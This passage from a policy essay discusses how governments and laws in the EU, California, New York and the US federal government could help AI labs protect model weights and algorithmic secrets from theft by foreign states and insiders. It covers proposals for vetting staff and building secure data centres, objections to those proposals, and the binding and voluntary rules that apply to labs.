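| Staff | Screen people with sensitive access, help labs control that access | CISA, CAISI, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Facilities | Study feasibility, build small prototypes, then build full-scale secure data centres | CAISI; Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce Departments |
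| Operations | Attack the most important AI systems every quarter as a test, gather and share intelligence on threats | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies |

The prototype data centres would run finished models but not train new ones. They could also take in a model found after training to need much stronger protection. The full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it runs the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo gives no total cost for the programme.

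Two to three years seems short for the data centres, because full construction would start only after the prototypes worked, and RAND's own estimate for SL5 was about five years. The other steps depend less on one another, and Nevo thinks each is worth taking even without a coordinated programme.

He also argues that preparing these tools does not in itself slow AI development. That is true, but someone still has to decide when to use them. If the government waits for proof that a model is strategically important, a foreign intelligence service may reach that conclusion first.

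### What only a state can supply

A company could pay for some of this work, such as auditing its code. Other parts need powers or knowledge that only a government has.

Governments could share classified information about attackers with AI labs. Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, who rated OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3, thinks both companies need access to classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. So many state attacks stay secret that a lab that plans only from published cases misses much of what it needs to know. Nevo wants faster security clearances for key employees so that agencies can brief them. Agencies will probably still hold back details that could reveal how they learned of a threat.

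A government can also check people more thoroughly than a private employer can. Nevo expects better screening may require changes to employment law. He cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, as a precedent.

Governments could go beyond screening and help with counter-intelligence. A company can watch what an engineer does on its own network, but it cannot intercept a foreign agency's communications to learn which engineer the agency is trying to recruit. Nevo wants intelligence agencies to collect information specifically on threats to AI systems. He also wants clear procedures for employees who receive threats, and perhaps protection for those who could undermine a system's security on their own.

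Government hackers could test a lab with zero-days, physical break-ins and an insider's credentials, which commercial testers cannot fully imitate. Such tests would be the best available evidence that a lab had reached SL4 or SL5. But an agency that found a useful flaw might be tempted to keep it for its own spying. Nevo would require labs to fix critical findings quickly, which helps only if the agency reports everything it finds.

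Finally, a state can punish thieves abroad. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended penalizing the "illicit extraction" of American models' abilities. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* questions how much sanctions for distillation would achieve, since nobody knows how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation. It argues instead for restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would also make stolen algorithmic insights less useful.

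Deterrence is probably weakest against the secret theft of weights. The victim may not notice, proving who did it can take years, and a government that spies on others has trouble arguing that espionage is intolerable. The United States sanctioned Linwei Ding's start-up almost three years after Google discovered his theft.

### From voluntary standards to state secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in spring 2024, took one of the strongest positions a few months later in a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. He called for isolated data centres, secure rooms for researchers, intensive vetting and strict limits on who could see which information. He thought protecting the labs' methods was even more urgent than protecting their model weights, because the labs were then developing the ideas that later models would depend on. He believed no private company could achieve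 such security without the government, and he expected the government to become directly involved in building the most advanced systems before the end of the decade.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes applying this degree of secrecy only to the most dangerous models. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to publish information and test for safety, and the state would enforce secrecy for their weights and new algorithms. High-risk models would require government-audited data centres, security clearances and a classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. The criteria would include how well a model plans and how independently it acts. Arnold presents the spending as a joint investment, since federal money would also strengthen the companies.

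Arnold's tiers are easier to justify than industry-wide secrecy, but some of his evidence is weak. He relies on a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI for the claim that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important intellectual property, including model weights. No public case confirms this. His argument only requires that such a theft be feasible, which the labs' own admissions support.

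Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA before she joined the White House, said in December 2026 that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Such a requirement need not involve state secrecy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes one way to introduce it gradually. Companies would first tell the government how they protect their model weights, then meet stricter rules as models improved, with help from intelligence agencies at SL4 and SL5. A government could enforce the rules by allowing only companies that comply to access large numbers of advanced chips.

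One of the companies concerned has also asked for binding rules. In a policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposes that large developers should have to:

- maintain a security programme that withstands outsiders and insiders, scaled to the harm a theft could do;
- give a government agency detailed documentation on request;
- test their protection of weights, algorithmic secrets and training systems, and report the types of weakness found and the progress of repairs.

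It also supports trials of government-run attacks on the labs, which is close to what Nevo wants. Anthropic has an interest in such rules because they would make its competitors pay for protection it already buys. The proposal doesn't name a minimum security level or a class of attacker, so the agency would have to decide what "scaled" means.

The Trump administration prefers voluntary cooperation. According to thezvi's *AI #176 Part 2*, Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser on AI, said it would put "sand in the gears" if companies needed "a team of lawyers" to satisfy an agency before releasing a model. Supporters of voluntary standards can also point out that security changes faster than regulation. Krishnan's objection applies more strongly to licences for new releases than to a rule about who may copy a model's weights, because a company could follow such a rule without needing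 permission to sell its product.

### Objections to a larger government role

Strict security would slow research, and an American rule would not slow Chinese developers, so the United States could lose part of its lead. But a lead is also worth less if a competitor can steal it. Arnold's tiers and Nevo's plan to prepare first both limit the slowdown to the models whose theft would matter most.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes. If the law treated a model and its methods as state secrets, independent researchers might not be able to examine either. A reviewer like the METR employee who tested Anthropic's monitoring would need a clearance and permission to publish. Even without such a law, CISA withheld its report on American telephone networks for four years. Arnold, who has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, accepts those harms for high-risk models. A narrower rule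 could keep network plans and egress limits secret while letting outside reviewers publish their conclusions.

Another objection is that power could become too concentrated. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn against creating a regulatory body that someone could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Government-owned data centres could instead concentrate power in the executive, because officials would control the buildings where the most capable models ran. When asked whether a future Democratic government could use the administration's methods to hold back AI, Krishnan said he thinks about "this government and this moment in time". Anthropic suggests safeguards in its framework, including equal treatment of all developers and court review.

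Governments also lose secrets. In 2015 the American agency that handled background checks for federal employees disclosed that intruders had taken records on 21.5 million people. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and attackers used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. Nevo's programme would create similar targets, because the government would hold personal files on the labs' most important staff and detailed lists of the labs' weaknesses. These breaches are a reason to leave each lab's information in separate places and to delete what the government no longer needs. They don't show that agencies protect secrets worse than companies do, since intelligence services are attacked constantly and their successes are rarely public.

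### What binds companies now

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately. Its code of practice sets out one way to comply, but companies may choose another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or ordering a model's recall.

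California has had its own law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), since September 2025. It places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed before the state revised it.

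| | Protection of weights | Attackers in view | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Specific measures for storage, copying and physical access | The company names them | The Commission's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | A published description of the company's practices, which it must follow | "Internal or external parties" | The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |
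| New York, RAISE Act | "Reasonable" cybersecurity protections, in the bill as passed | No class specified in the group's description | The state, with which developers must register |

The European code is the most specific. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it requires a company to keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and to prevent the weights from being copied to devices it does not manage. The company must also restrict entry to data centres and inspect them for unauthorised people and equipment. These measures resemble parts of RAND's SL2 and SL3.

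The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires the attackers a company names to include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any others it expects. A company therefore has to include states only if it judges that they are likely to attack. According to *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a developer's published plan, an exemption limits the protections to models at least as capable as some available open-weight model. This is sensible because attackers have no need to steal a model that is worse than one they can download for free.

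The AI Office receives a safety and security report before a model goes on the market, and companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. A theft of model weights would presumably count as a serious breach.

California's law sets no minimum level of protection. A large developer must publish how it approaches the security of unreleased weights, follow what it has published, and explain any material change within 30 days. It must not make materially false statements about its compliance. Because more detailed promises create greater legal duties, a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less. The developer may leave out details to protect trade secrets or its security, but it must describe and justify the omission and keep the full text for five years.

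The duty to report has a larger gap. Unauthorised access to the weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under this definition, a developer that discovered a foreign state had copied its best model would apparently not have to report the theft itself if it knew of no injury. If it did have to report, it would normally have 15 days. Anthropic's proposed federal rule keeps the 15 days but covers any theft of weights from a large developer's models, whether or not anyone has been hurt. This small change would let the government warn other labs before they lost their own models.

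The RAISE Act could have gone further than California's law, because a duty to have reasonable protections lets a court judge a company by more than its own promises. But before the law was final, the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's approach.

### American federal action to December 2026

In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the US government asks defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers on protecting AI from hackers and insiders. It also calls for technical standards for high-security data centres. Both measures are part of Nevo's sprint, but the plan places no duty on the labs.

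In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would allow the government to suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill otherwise largely turns the Californian and New York approach into federal law, without requiring companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any set level. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would enforce the act. The states would permanently lose their own powers in this area, so nobody could act if the under secretary chose not to.

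CAISI has a part in three of the sprint's five areas, but its head left that same month after three months in the post. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary on 13 August about the centre's lack of permanent leadership. Without that leadership, the centre would struggle to take on a feasibility study for an SL5 data centre.

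On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarises part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

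The four commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not mention the theft of weights or require companies to keep intruders out of their own systems. Each company promises internal controls on its models' abilities and behaviour, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of its board. The controls are supposed to stop models from breaking into other people's systems.

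An auditor could still look at weight security, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could use those meetings to set a minimum level of protection for weights. Spending on security would then put each company at less of a competitive disadvantage. Without inspections or penalties, though, each company could save money by doing less than it had promised.
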